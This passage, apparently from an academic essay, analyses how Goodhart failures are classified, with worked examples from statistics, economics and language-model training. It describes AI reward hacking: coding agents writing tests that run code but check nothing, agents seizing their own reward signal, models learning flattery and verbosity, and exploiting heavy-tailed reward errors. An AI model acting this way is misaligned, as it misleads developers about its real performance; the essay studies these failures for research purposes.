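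*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) contains a similar pair. It applies the four labels to coding agents that satisfy the letter of a request but not its intent. In the example labelled extremal, an agent told to maximise test coverage writes tests that run every line of code but check nothing. In the one labelled causal, an agent told to add unit tests writes tests that pass, but without the careful development work that normally connects tests with correct code. The test files could be identical. The causal description includes development work as a common cause of good tests and correct code, while the extremal description leaves it out and treats coverage as a quantity that the agent has pushed too far. These are brief illustrations, and the researchers may never have compared them. But they also say that each label calls for a different remedy, so a developer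 who finds empty tests would need to know which remedy to use.

### Selecting for a disturbance and setting it

One could object that these disputes are only about names, because selecting for a disturbance and setting it have different effects whether we call the disturbance noise or D.

In the pedometer example, picking staff by step count gave an average V of 1.2 and moving the car park gave 0, and neither figure depends on what we call the walk. The regulator mostly wants to know whether raising the proxy will raise the goal. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk abstract, argues for putting that question first. On this view, optimisation fails when improvements in the proxy stop matching improvements in the goal, and the correlation between the two is not the relevant relationship.

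However, those figures compare selecting by step count with setting the walk. Selecting people by the length of their walk would also give 0, as recruiting dog owners did, because nothing in the graph affects both D and V. Suppose that living in the countryside gives people a longer walk from the station and also makes them fitter through weekend hiking. People with long walks are then fitter than average, but moving the car park still makes nobody fitter. Selecting for a disturbance can therefore differ from setting it, depending on what causes the disturbance, and the analyst can only find out by adding those causes to the graph.

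The objection works best for causes that never varied in the reference population. The email filter was not running on any day before it was written, so it contributed nothing to the noise, and no amount of selection among those days will find one on which it emptied the inbox. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for such causes when they describe an agent who exploits something that was "unobserved or constant" in the regulator's original model. The failure cannot be regressional if the cause was constant, which old records can show, but a cause that was merely unobserved may have been part of the noise.

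The analyst still has to decide which varying disturbances to include in the graph. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model in which the length of a response is a variable but the error in assessing its content is noise. Such errors presumably have causes too, but length differs because somebody can easily make a response longer. It seems sensible to include whatever somebody can change, which would put the car park, the email filter and the manager's power in their graphs. Under this rule, the right graph depends on who is acting. A fault in the reward program may be noise when the agent has no access to the program, but if the agent can edit the program, the analyst needs to add a W.

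## Selecting, intervening and other agents: who is said to act

Garrabrant's test classifies a failure as causal if it disappears when the regulator samples cases with a high U instead of producing them. But an analyst has to decide what counts as the optimiser before they can say which cases it produced and which already existed.

### Choosing a model or changing its answers

Training a language model shows how much the classification can depend on this decision. A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers usually train it by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most improves a score.

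Suppose a developer wants a model to write accurate summaries and trains it on readers' ratings (U). Readers like flattery (F) as well as accuracy (V), so U = V + F. In the summaries the model wrote before training, V and F are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and V has variance 1 while F has variance only 0.25. By the shrinkage formula, summaries rated 3 have an average accuracy of 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4.

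Now let each case be a whole parameter setting, with U, V and F averaged over everything a model with that setting would write. Some settings would flatter constantly and others never, so suppose F has variance 4, while V still has variance 1. Settings with an average rating of 3 then have an average accuracy of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

After training, the model's summaries average U = 3 and V = 0.6. One analyst takes summaries as the cases and says that training changed how the model writes them. Sampling old summaries with a rating of 3 would have given an average V of 2.4, in line with the old relation. The failure doesn't occur under sampling, so this analyst classifies it as causal. Another analyst takes parameter settings as the cases and says that training picked one of them. Sampling settings with a rating of 3 gives an average V of 0.6, the same as the developer got. The failure also occurs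 under sampling, so this analyst classifies it as regressional.

Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The analyst who talks about settings has a weaker case in one respect, because nobody has observed the population of settings, and gradient descent follows a single path through it instead of sampling it at random. The comparison with old summaries has a practical weakness, because only about 4 in 1,000 of them were rated 3 or more, and the developer would have had to generate hundreds of candidates for every summary kept.

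### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, separates two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try any option and get a score for each, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that tests one candidate solution after another. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile's guidance system, can take only one path through the world. Each move affects which moves are possible next, and nobody sees how the other paths would have ended. Control therefore always involves intervening, whereas selection can leave the world unchanged.

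Demski tries several ways of making the distinction precise and is not fully satisfied with any of them. Perhaps selection is optimisation with perfect feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Perhaps in selection earlier choices don't affect later ones. That is also true of a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, and Demski calls this control because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull. The best candidate is that selection cares only about the end result, while control cares about every step. Yet natural selection, which Demski regards as obviously a selection process, has no final step. (A reader replied that natural selection is a poor example anyway, because how well an organism does depends on what has already evolved around it.)

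Demski considers the view that "selection" and "control" describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. A chess program is a controller when we ask how it does in a real game, where it cannot take moves back, and a selection process when we ask how it searches through possible moves. The summary-writing model can be analyzed in the same two ways, which is why it could get two labels.

Manheim treats selection and control as the ends of a continuum. In pure selection, looking at a case affects nothing else, while in pure control the only way to learn about a case is to go there. Building a rocket involves several points on this continuum, as engineers search through simulated designs, then build prototypes and test them to destruction, and finally guide a single rocket in flight. Manheim places gradient descent between the extremes. It moves through the space of options step by step,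 as a controller does, but in nearly all applications it is still selection.

One of Manheim's examples is a problem for the sampling test. Suppose engineers launch many test rockets to pick the best design, and the tests leave so much debris in orbit that later rockets collide with it. Manheim calls this a causal failure within a selection process, because the sampling changed the thing sampled. Garrabrant's test assumes that sampling changes nothing, but here the proposed cure would add more debris. An analyst who counts the launches as the optimiser's own actions can keep the causal label. One who counts only the choice among recorded results would say that conditions changed while the results came in, which fits an extremal change of regime.

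In another example, someone fills a cup by getting the water level close to the top. If they pour too much, the water spills, and Manheim calls this extremal. If they move the cup to catch more water and break it against a wall, Manheim calls this causal, and points out that it takes very little optimisation. But the person acts on the cup or the water in both cases, so the difference between selecting and intervening cannot separate them. Manheim instead distinguishes the causal case by its new variable, the cup's position. An analyst who recorded only how hard the person tried to catch water would find in both cases that trying harder helped up to a point and then stopped helping.

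### Does gradient descent behave like sampling?

Garrabrant has also asked whether picking the best of many random points is a fair model of gradient descent. Garrabrant worried that human approval might be a good guide when people sample plans, even in large numbers, but a bad one when a local search has shaped the plans to win approval.

One reply to that question, in *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart*, describes a small experiment. The experimenters used one small neural network as a random "true" function, V, and trained a second network, U, to imitate it from 50 sampled points. They drew a million random points, moved a copy of each 50 gradient steps uphill on U, and compared moved and unmoved points with equal U. The moved points had lower V. When the experimenters instead picked the point with the highest U from 100 random points, its V was the same as for any other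 random point with that U, as one would expect.

So how a point reached a high U mattered, and by Garrabrant's test that part of the shortfall is causal. However, the result reversed when the experimenters trained the imitation to match the true function's slopes instead of its values. Points moved by gradient descent then had a higher V than random points with equal U. Gradient descent evidently differs from sampling, but it isn't always worse. Others in the discussion doubted that we can learn much from random functions about the proxies people actually use. The reversal gives some reason to share that doubt, because it came from changing a detail of how the experimenters built the proxy.

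### Controllers and wireheading

Demski has tentatively suggested that the four labels suit only selection, except perhaps for the causal one. A Goodhart failure needs a proxy that the system optimises and a goal to compare it with. A selection process receives explicit scores, so we can ask whether those scores match what its designers wanted. With a controller such as a missile, observers have to infer its goal from its path, and it's unclear what would count as its proxy. If a controller plans by searching through options internally, the labels could apply to that search.

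Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the system responds to a definite reward signal even when it acts as a controller. Its characteristic failure is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Demski remarked that wireheading had never fit well under any of the four labels, and wondered whether the distinction between selection and control was the reason. Demski endorsed all this only weakly, and soon replaced the claim that the labels don't apply to controllers with the claim that applying them is more complicated.

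*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively defines wireheading as an adversarial failure in which the agent finds it easier to deceive the person in charge than to achieve the goal. Krakovna and Kumar classified tampering with the reward as causal. In the adversarial description, the designer is the regulator and the agent is a separate party with its own goal, whereas in the causal description the agent is the optimiser and has set U directly.

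The sampling test doesn't settle which label applies. If we sample high-reward episodes from a time when no agent could reach the reward signal, the agents in those episodes did the task, which favours the causal label. But a designer who trains many agents and keeps the one with the highest reward is already sampling, and may well keep one that has taken control of the signal.

### The teacher who alters marks

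The same shift explains why Manheim and Garrabrant give two labels to the case of the teacher with the mark book. Suppose 10 pupils in a class of 100 have earned top marks, and the teacher also records top marks for 10 others who have learned little.

If the teacher is the regulator, the existing cases are the marks before the alteration. Sampling top marks from those gives 10 pupils who know the material. The failure disappears, so it is causal.

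Suppose the regulator is instead the head teacher, who doesn't change any marks but picks the 20 pupils with the highest marks for an advanced class, where half of them struggle. Switching to sampling can't help, because the head was already sampling. The failure is adversarial because someone with a different goal produced the misleading marks. If a school inspector treats the whole school as the regulator, the teacher is again part of the optimiser and the failure is again classified as causal.

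The adversarial label also requires the outside party to be an agent with a goal. Suppose a software fault had added the 10 top marks. The head would have had the same list of 20 names and the same disappointing class, but most analysts would call the fault noise and the failure regressional. This supports an objection in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap, or that they cover every case, when one is defined by agents and others by statistics. Its writer has since more or less accepted a taxonomy with this weakness as the best anyone can realistically do.

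### Cobras, manuscripts and power stations

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures according to whether the regulator uses incentives. Their main case with incentives is the cobra effect. In a story they treat as possibly apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The authorities' goal V was fewer live cobras, and their proxy U was the number of dead ones handed in. The reward gave people a reason to raise U, and they did so by breeding cobras, a cause of U that the authorities had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the breeding as metric manipulation, one of their causal subtypes, but the failure is adversarial because an agent manipulated the metric instead of the regulator.

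They also allow for a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agents only select. For instance, hunters might collect the reward by killing the cobras that are easiest to catch, which might live far from any village. The reward would then do little to make villagers safer, even though nobody had bred cobras.

An agent can take advantage of a selection it knows is coming, even without incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of this, which we can illustrate with an editor who picks manuscripts by a reviewer's rating. The rating is U = V + X, where V is quality and X is the reviewer's error, which averages zero. A company wants favourable mentions of its products in print (W) and knows the reviewer's tastes. It sends in manuscripts for which W × X is high. Either they praise the products and the reviewer overrates them, or they criticise the products and the reviewer underrates them.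 The editor then picks the manuscripts with high ratings, which excludes most of the critical ones, so the published manuscripts favour the company. Across all manuscripts, W × X was uncorrelated with W, so the company's policy would have looked pointless to anyone who didn't know about the editor. Nobody altered a manuscript or a rating. An analyst who leaves the company out of the model would see only an editor who picked overrated manuscripts, and would call the failure regressional.

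In a comment under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim argues more generally that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) develops this idea and shows that the other agents need not intend harm. In what the paper calls accidental steering, several agents together push a system past a limit that none of them could reach alone. Suppose three herders each put 4 cows on a common that can feed 10. Adding a cow increases the milk up to 10 cows and reduces it beyond that. A herder who counts the neighbours' cows as part of the state of the pasture will describe an extremal failure. A herder who thinks of the neighbours as people pursuing their own milk may well call it adversarial.

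Manheim observes that modellers tend to reduce other agents' behaviour to noise or assume that no adversary exists. The paper mentions electricity markets that set prices by a known formula. An owner of power stations can time maintenance shutdowns to move the price, as Enron legally did. An analyst who models the shutdowns as random breakdowns would attribute the resulting prices to bad luck. Whether the company planned the shutdowns is a matter of fact. Cases are harder when people know everything that happened and still disagree about whether an agent was involved.

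### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Experiments can test whether a system meets this definition.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change, it will adapt by going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the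 pipe were wider.

A system could change its behaviour for no purpose, so Kenton and colleagues also require that the adaptation stop when the behaviour no longer has any effect. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it ended up, moving the cheese should not alter the choice. They prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind recover the correct diagram of who is deciding and what each agent wants. One assumption, which few people satisfy, is that every agent always chooses optimally.

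They say explicitly that the answer depends on the variables in the model. For example, a model might include a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three variables, the method finds that somebody chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

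The number of agents can change too. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each will bring. Kenton and colleagues draw this system as two agents with different goals, and also as a single agent in a less detailed diagram. Suppose the actor keeps choosing an action that the critic overrates. An analyst using the two-agent diagram could say that the actor is exploiting the critic's mistake, and might call the failure adversarial. In the one-agent diagram, the system has just picked an option that it overestimated, so the failure is regressional.

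Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires a prior choice by the observer. An observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person holding it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer chooses, as Kenton and colleagues found. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description of a device whose goal is 20 degrees. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

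Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. It is convincing that a frame must be chosen. They also call the choice arbitrary, which is a stronger claim and is in tension with their suggestion that observers might prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. For a Goodhart failure, some frames are plainly worse than others. Treating the fault in the marking software as a schemer, for example, would lead the head to expect it to try to hide.

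Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This describes a consequence of the view without refuting it. They also offer an alternative, which divides systems into those that only react to the present input, those that also have internal states but follow fixed rules, and those that change their own rules as a result of what they have done. On their account, only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are.

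An advantage of the proposal is that researchers can measure whether a system's rules change. But they still have to decide what counts as a rule and what counts as a state, the choice Abel and colleagues pointed to. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats among systems that merely react and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with internal states, although bang-bang control is usually another name for on/off control.

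### Changing the metric to see who adapts

Even so, a defender of the adversarial label can reasonably reply that the regulator can test for gaming by changing the metric and watching what happens. An agent that is gaming the metric will adapt to the change, unlike a mechanism.

Suppose the head announces that rewards for teachers will depend on attendance instead of marks. A teacher who altered marks for the reward now has a reason to alter the attendance register, while the software fault will go on adding top marks. In the cobra story, if the authorities switch the reward to dead rats, breeders should switch to rats. If the extra cobras had come from a wet summer, the new reward would not affect them.

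The second check of Kenton and colleagues is useful here because mechanisms, like agents, can respond to a new metric. If a school replaces multiple-choice tests with essays, a scanner that used to misread answer sheets will stop producing wrong marks, though it had no motive to produce them. The school can distinguish the scanner from a cheating teacher by keeping the test and announcing that the marks no longer have any consequences. The teacher then has no reason to cheat, but the scanner makes as many errors as before.

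Abel and colleagues' point about adaptation doesn't undermine this test. We can say that the teacher adapted, or that the teacher followed a fixed rule of falsifying whatever the head rewards. Either way, we should expect somebody to alter the register. If nobody does, the result is harder to interpret, because the teacher might have found attendance more difficult to fake or might not have heard about the change.

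The analyst must also decide what to include in the system being tested. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat will carry on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning. A trained system with fixed parameters generally will not adapt if the effects of its actions change, but the training process would have produced a different system if the change had been present during training.

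If readers start to penalise flattery, the developer's summary-writing model may go on flattering until the developer retrains it. The training process adapts to the new ratings, and the developer runs that process, so calling the failure adversarial on these grounds would make part of the regulator its own adversary. Many language models, however, can adjust their answers with no change to their parameters when the prompt describes a new scoring rule. If a model stops flattering when given such a prompt, and ignores the rule when told that nobody will score the summary, it passes both checks without any help from its training process. The developer then has a better case for treating it as a separate agent.

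## Outside the normal range: what the extremal label assumes

To call a failure extremal, an analyst must supply a reference population, which sets the ordinary range of the proxy, and a relation between U and V fitted to that population, which sets how much V the regulator should have got. Belenky and colleagues use a simpler definition, under which a failure is extremal if more optimisation past some threshold makes the true objective worse. By that definition, any curve of V against U that rises and then falls shows an extremal failure. But such curves have several causes, and some of them leave the relation between U and V unchanged.

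### A rule that is too simple, and a rule that stops applying

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two subtypes. In one, model insufficiency, the regulator has fitted a rule that is roughly right where the data lie and gets worse further out. This often happens in machine learning when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Suppose that V = U − 0.1U² and the data cover values of U from 0 to 2. The straight line V = 0.07 + 0.8U is off by at most 0.07 in that range, and a little noise in the data would hide the error. At U = 10 the line gives a V of about 8, but the true value is 0.

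In a change of regime, the regulator has the right rule for the observed region, but another rule applies beyond it:

- V = U + x, where U ≤ a
- V = U + y, where U > a

Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples about wind. In the first, instruments may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, which changes the relation between measured speed and damage even though the air behaves as before. In the second, the physical relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground. Someone who had learned the relation within that layer perfectly would still mispredict the wind speed at a turbine flown above it on a kite.

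The two subtypes are hard to tell apart because a polynomial with enough terms can closely follow a sharp bend. An analyst who allows such polynomials can say that the regulator's rule was too simple, while another would say that the rule changed.

Garrabrant's cut-off normal distribution, in which a circle limits the possible combinations of U and V, doesn't fit neatly into either subtype. Suppose U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6, and the circle has radius 5.

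| Proxy value U | Average V without the circle | Average V with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The circle removes only about 1 point in 11,000, and fewer than 1 in a million of the remaining points have a U above 4.5. An analyst who fits V = 0.6U to an ordinary sample will therefore say that the relation breaks down around U = 4. An analyst who knows about the circle can calculate the right-hand column in advance, using the same normal distribution throughout. This second analyst expects V to fall and sees no broken relation in the same points.

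### Turning a broken relation into a missing variable

We can redescribe any change of regime in a similar way by adding a variable. Let S be a switch that is 0 when U is at or below a and 1 when U is above it. Then

V = U + x + (y − x)S

for every value of U. When S = 0 the last term vanishes and leaves V = U + x. When S = 1 the two x terms cancel and leave V = U + y.

For example, let a = 10, x = 0 and y = −6. V is then 9 at U = 9 but 5 at U = 11, where a regulator who had fitted V = U expected 11. In the original description, the relation broke at U = 10, whereas in the new one a single relation holds everywhere and the regulator overlooked S, which was 0 in all the earlier data.

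Manheim and Garrabrant come close to this when they classify an ignored cause that acts nonlinearly as a change of regime. The term (y − x)S is such a cause. They keep the extremal label, and the sampling test supports it here because every case with U = 11 has S = 1, whether the regulator picked it or produced it.

As defined, S depends entirely on U, so nobody can change S while holding U fixed, and the two descriptions make the same predictions. If S corresponds to nothing outside the equation, it is only a name for the break. In the wind examples, S stands for something physical. An engineer can fit a sturdier instrument, which keeps S at 0 in the same wind. The boundary layer is usually deeper by day than at night, so a height of 500 metres may lie inside it at noon and above it at midnight. S is then a separate variable. If the wind records cover day and night but leave out the hour,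 the effect of S at 500 metres will look like scatter, and an analyst would probably count it as noise. Krakovna and Kumar's doubts about where regressional failures end and extremal ones begin are understandable, because a gap in the records can move a failure from one category to the other.

### The nail factory

Proxies can also fail because the regulator gives up something valuable to raise them. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth discusses the old story of Soviet planners who judged nail factories by the number of nails they made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In Wentworth's causal graph, the number, size and strength of the nails separately affect their economic value. Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to install. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so a factory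 can raise the proxy by making smaller nails.

This doesn't always do harm. A factory with a randomly chosen mould might be making giant useless nails, and a smaller mould would then improve both number and size. Wentworth argues that most real factories have already made the improvements that require no trade-offs, so they are at a Pareto optimum, where they can't improve one thing without making another worse. Even from there, V may rise at first, because a perfectionist factory may be making too few nails.

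Suppose a factory uses 60 kilograms of steel a day and can choose among four moulds:

| Weight of a nail | Nails per day (U) | Worth of one nail | Value of a day's output (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 grams | 6,000 | 2 kopecks | 120 roubles |
| 5 grams | 12,000 | 1.5 kopecks | 180 roubles |
| 2 grams | 30,000 | 0.3 kopecks | 90 roubles |
| 1 gram | 60,000 | 0 kopecks | 0 roubles |

If the ordinary factories all had the same machines and steel and used moulds between 5 and 10 grams, the failure looks extremal. Within that range, more nails meant more value, but the planners pushed the factory beyond it, past the best trade-off.

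Suppose instead that the ordinary factories all used the 5-gram mould and differed only in their machines and steel. A factory that made 30,000 nails would then be two and a half times as large as the one in the table. Picking such a factory gives nails worth 450 roubles, while reaching the same count with a 2-gram mould gives nails worth 90. The failure is causal by the sampling test, because the mould changes the size of the nails as well as their number. If there were many large factories, a count of 30,000 need not be unusual.

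For the regressional reading, suppose that both machines and moulds varied and the analyst leaves nail size out of the graph. Planners who pick the factories with the highest counts will get some with many machines and some with tiny nails. Size is then part of N, along with everything else that makes the count an inexact measure of value. This reading has a weakness, because the simplest regressional model assumes that N and V are independent, but smaller nails raise U and, beyond a certain point, lower V. Planners with good records could learn which of these histories was true, but real factories probably differed in both machines and moulds, and the analyst would still have to choose what to include in the graph.

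Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a general version of this trade-off, in which the proxy covers only some of the features that matter. In one example, V is the sum of happiness (h) and beauty (b), neither can go below 0, and limited resources require that 2^h + 2^b ≤ 20. V is highest, at about 6.64, when h and b are both about 3.32. A regulator who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends with h at about 4.25 and b at 0, so V is about 4.25.

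The formula for V and the limit on resources are the same at every point, and the model contains no noise. Whether the regulator has done harm depends on the starting point. If h and b both start at 3, V falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth proves that harm eventually follows under a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. A factory that already makes decent nails probably meets this condition. The proof covers only where optimisation ends up, so the planners can't use it to work out how far they can safely push the count.

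These models have no agreed label. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* classifies trade-off models as extremal, while Wentworth explains the nail factory using the paths in a causal graph.

### Noise that makes the goal stop rising or fall

In the model U = V + N, with noise N independent of the goal V, heavy-tailed noise can make V fall without any trade-off, as the pedometer example suggested for very high step counts. Noise is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value increases. Wentworth quotes John Maxwell's point that if the noise has roughly constant magnitude, the best policy is still to maximise the proxy as hard as possible. This is right for light-tailed noise, such as normally distributed noise, but can fail for heavy-tailed noise.

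El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens as the regulator keeps a smaller and smaller share of cases with the highest U. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation between U and V among the remaining cases is close to zero, and a strong one if it is negative. Their main theorems and calculations cover these combinations:

| Goal V | Noise N | Correlation among the top cases | Average V as selection gets stronger |
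|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 past a certain threshold | Rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | Approaches 0 very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls back to its overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than V | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than V | Turns negative | Rises, then eventually falls |

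The negative correlations arise because power-law noise overshoots a higher threshold by more on average. Suppose the noise has a density that falls as the fourth power of its size. Noise known only to exceed some large value then averages 1.5 times that value. If we select cases with U of at least 10, a case with V = 1 needs noise of at least 9, which averages 13.5, so its U averages 14.5. A case with V = 0 needs noise of at least 10, which averages 15, so its U averages 15. Among the selected cases, those with a lower V therefore tend to have a higher U.

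A high correlation in the ordinary data gives little protection against this. For power-law noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against keeping less than about the top 49% of cases when the correlation is 0.9, or the top 14% when it is 0.99. To pick the top 1% safely, a regulator would need a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding rule for normal noise, a regulator with a correlation of 0.99 could safely keep as few as about one case in 50 billion. Apart from a few outliers, the regulator facing power-law noise and the one facing normal noise might have very similar records.

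These definitions depend on correlation, but a regulator cares about V itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore define four outcomes that also take account of average V:

- No Goodhart: the correlation stays positive and V approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation approaches 0, but V still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: average V stays below some level short of its maximum.
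- Strong: average V approaches its minimum.

Normal noise is benign under this scheme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the failure strong when a uniform goal is combined with power-law noise, but here it is weak, because V returns to its average rather than its minimum. So even the strength of a failure depends partly on whether the analyst judges it by the correlation or by the goal.

In all the cases with independent noise, U = V + N holds across the full range of U. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore treats the heavy-tailed failure as regressional, and its technical sequel is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Under Belenky and colleagues' definition, the failure would be extremal whenever V rises and then falls. The regressional label seems better here, because the regulator has not entered a new regime and the noise at the top comes from the same distribution as the noise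 everywhere else. A decline in V at high values of U is therefore not enough to show an extremal failure.

An example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang is harder to label. They simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. They ranked 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system by a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the top-ranked version scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang associate the failure with a heavy-tailed discrepancy between measure and goal, which suggests the regressional label. But the discrepancy arose because one number in the measure's formula was wrong, and an analyst could reasonably call that model insufficiency.

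### Noise that depends on the goal

Independent noise can cancel the benefit of selection, but it can't make selection worse on average than choosing at random. A case with a higher V is always at least as likely to pass a threshold on U, so the average V of the cases that pass can't be below the overall average. (The average V at a single value of U can be, as in the earlier table, where V averaged −1.5 at U = 7.) If planners select every factory above a certain nail count and get nails worth less than the average factory's, independent noise is not the explanation.

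Dependence between V and N is harmless in some cases. When both are normally distributed, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that average V keeps growing in proportion to the threshold on U, provided V varies more than N. If V has variance 1 and N has variance 0.5, V averages about 0.67 times the threshold when the two are independent, 0.6 times the threshold when their covariance is 0.5, and the full threshold when their covariance is −0.5.

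Dependence can be much more harmful when the noise is heavy-tailed. In another of their models, V has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large noise mostly occurs where V is small. If the noise is never below 1 and follows a power law with a shape parameter of 3, cases with U above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. With a shape parameter of 4, the average falls to about 0.000001, so a lighter tail can give a worse result.

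A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that light-tailed noise can also produce a rise and fall if it depends on V. V is normal with variance 1. The noise is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of V. A U of 10 requires either a V of 10 with no noise, which almost never happens, or a V between −1 and 1 with noise of around 10, which is much more likely. By my calculation from this model, average V is about 0.9 at U = 2 and 0.3 at U = 4, then climbs slowly towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since a high U is most likely to come from a V near the top of the noisy band.) One analyst could call this regressional because the proxy is still the goal plus unbiased noise, while another could call it extremal because the noise is distributed differently in different regions.

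Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found that the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and goal explains why true reward rises and then falls in some language-model experiments.

To keep a language model in its normal range while training it on a reward, developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original answers gets a reward of 10,000 by mistake, and the rest get about 0. Making such answers ten times as common raises the average reward from 1 to 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0014. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain an arbitrarily high reward this way, with hardly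 any divergence and no improvement in V. The model has then stayed in its normal range as measured by KL divergence, but a developer who looked at its highest-scoring answers would probably conclude that it had left that range.

The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward avoids the severe form of this failure, provided the tails are not too heavy.

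### Why the label is still useful

Extrapolating beyond the observed data is dangerous whatever graph the analyst draws. A regulator who pushes U to an unobserved level is guessing about V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives an example from machine learning, in which a vision model that learned to recognise insects in natural photographs may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background, because it has learned to associate insects with foliage. The paper points out that far more rules fit any finite set of training data than are correct outside it.

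Maier and colleagues also argue that developers cannot know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that optimisation of general-purpose AI systems should have a principled limit. The first claim is somewhat too strong as a general rule, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang can give a rough stopping point when they know the tails, and an engineer can read an instrument's limits in its manual. But regulators rarely know the tails, because the cases that would reveal them are rare, and complex goals have no manual. Most regulators are therefore probably closer to the situation Maier and colleagues describe.

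This is a good reason to keep the extremal label, at least as a description of the regulator's evidence. Before anything goes wrong, a regulator can check the records to see whether anyone has observed V at this level of U, without settling whether a switch is missing or the noise has a heavy tail. But the records have to cover more than the proxy. A count of 30,000 nails may be normal for a large factory that has never used a 2-gram mould, and the vision model can fail on a photograph that is unusual only in its background.

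## Longer answers from reward models: one feature, several labels

Developers ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and use the results to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores, because having people judge every answer used in training would cost too much. The score an answer gets is the proxy U, and the quality people would find in it is the goal V.

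Reward models have often given higher scores to longer answers, and language models trained on those scores have often become long-winded. A single paper has used this pattern to illustrate two different labels.

### A gold model in place of human judges

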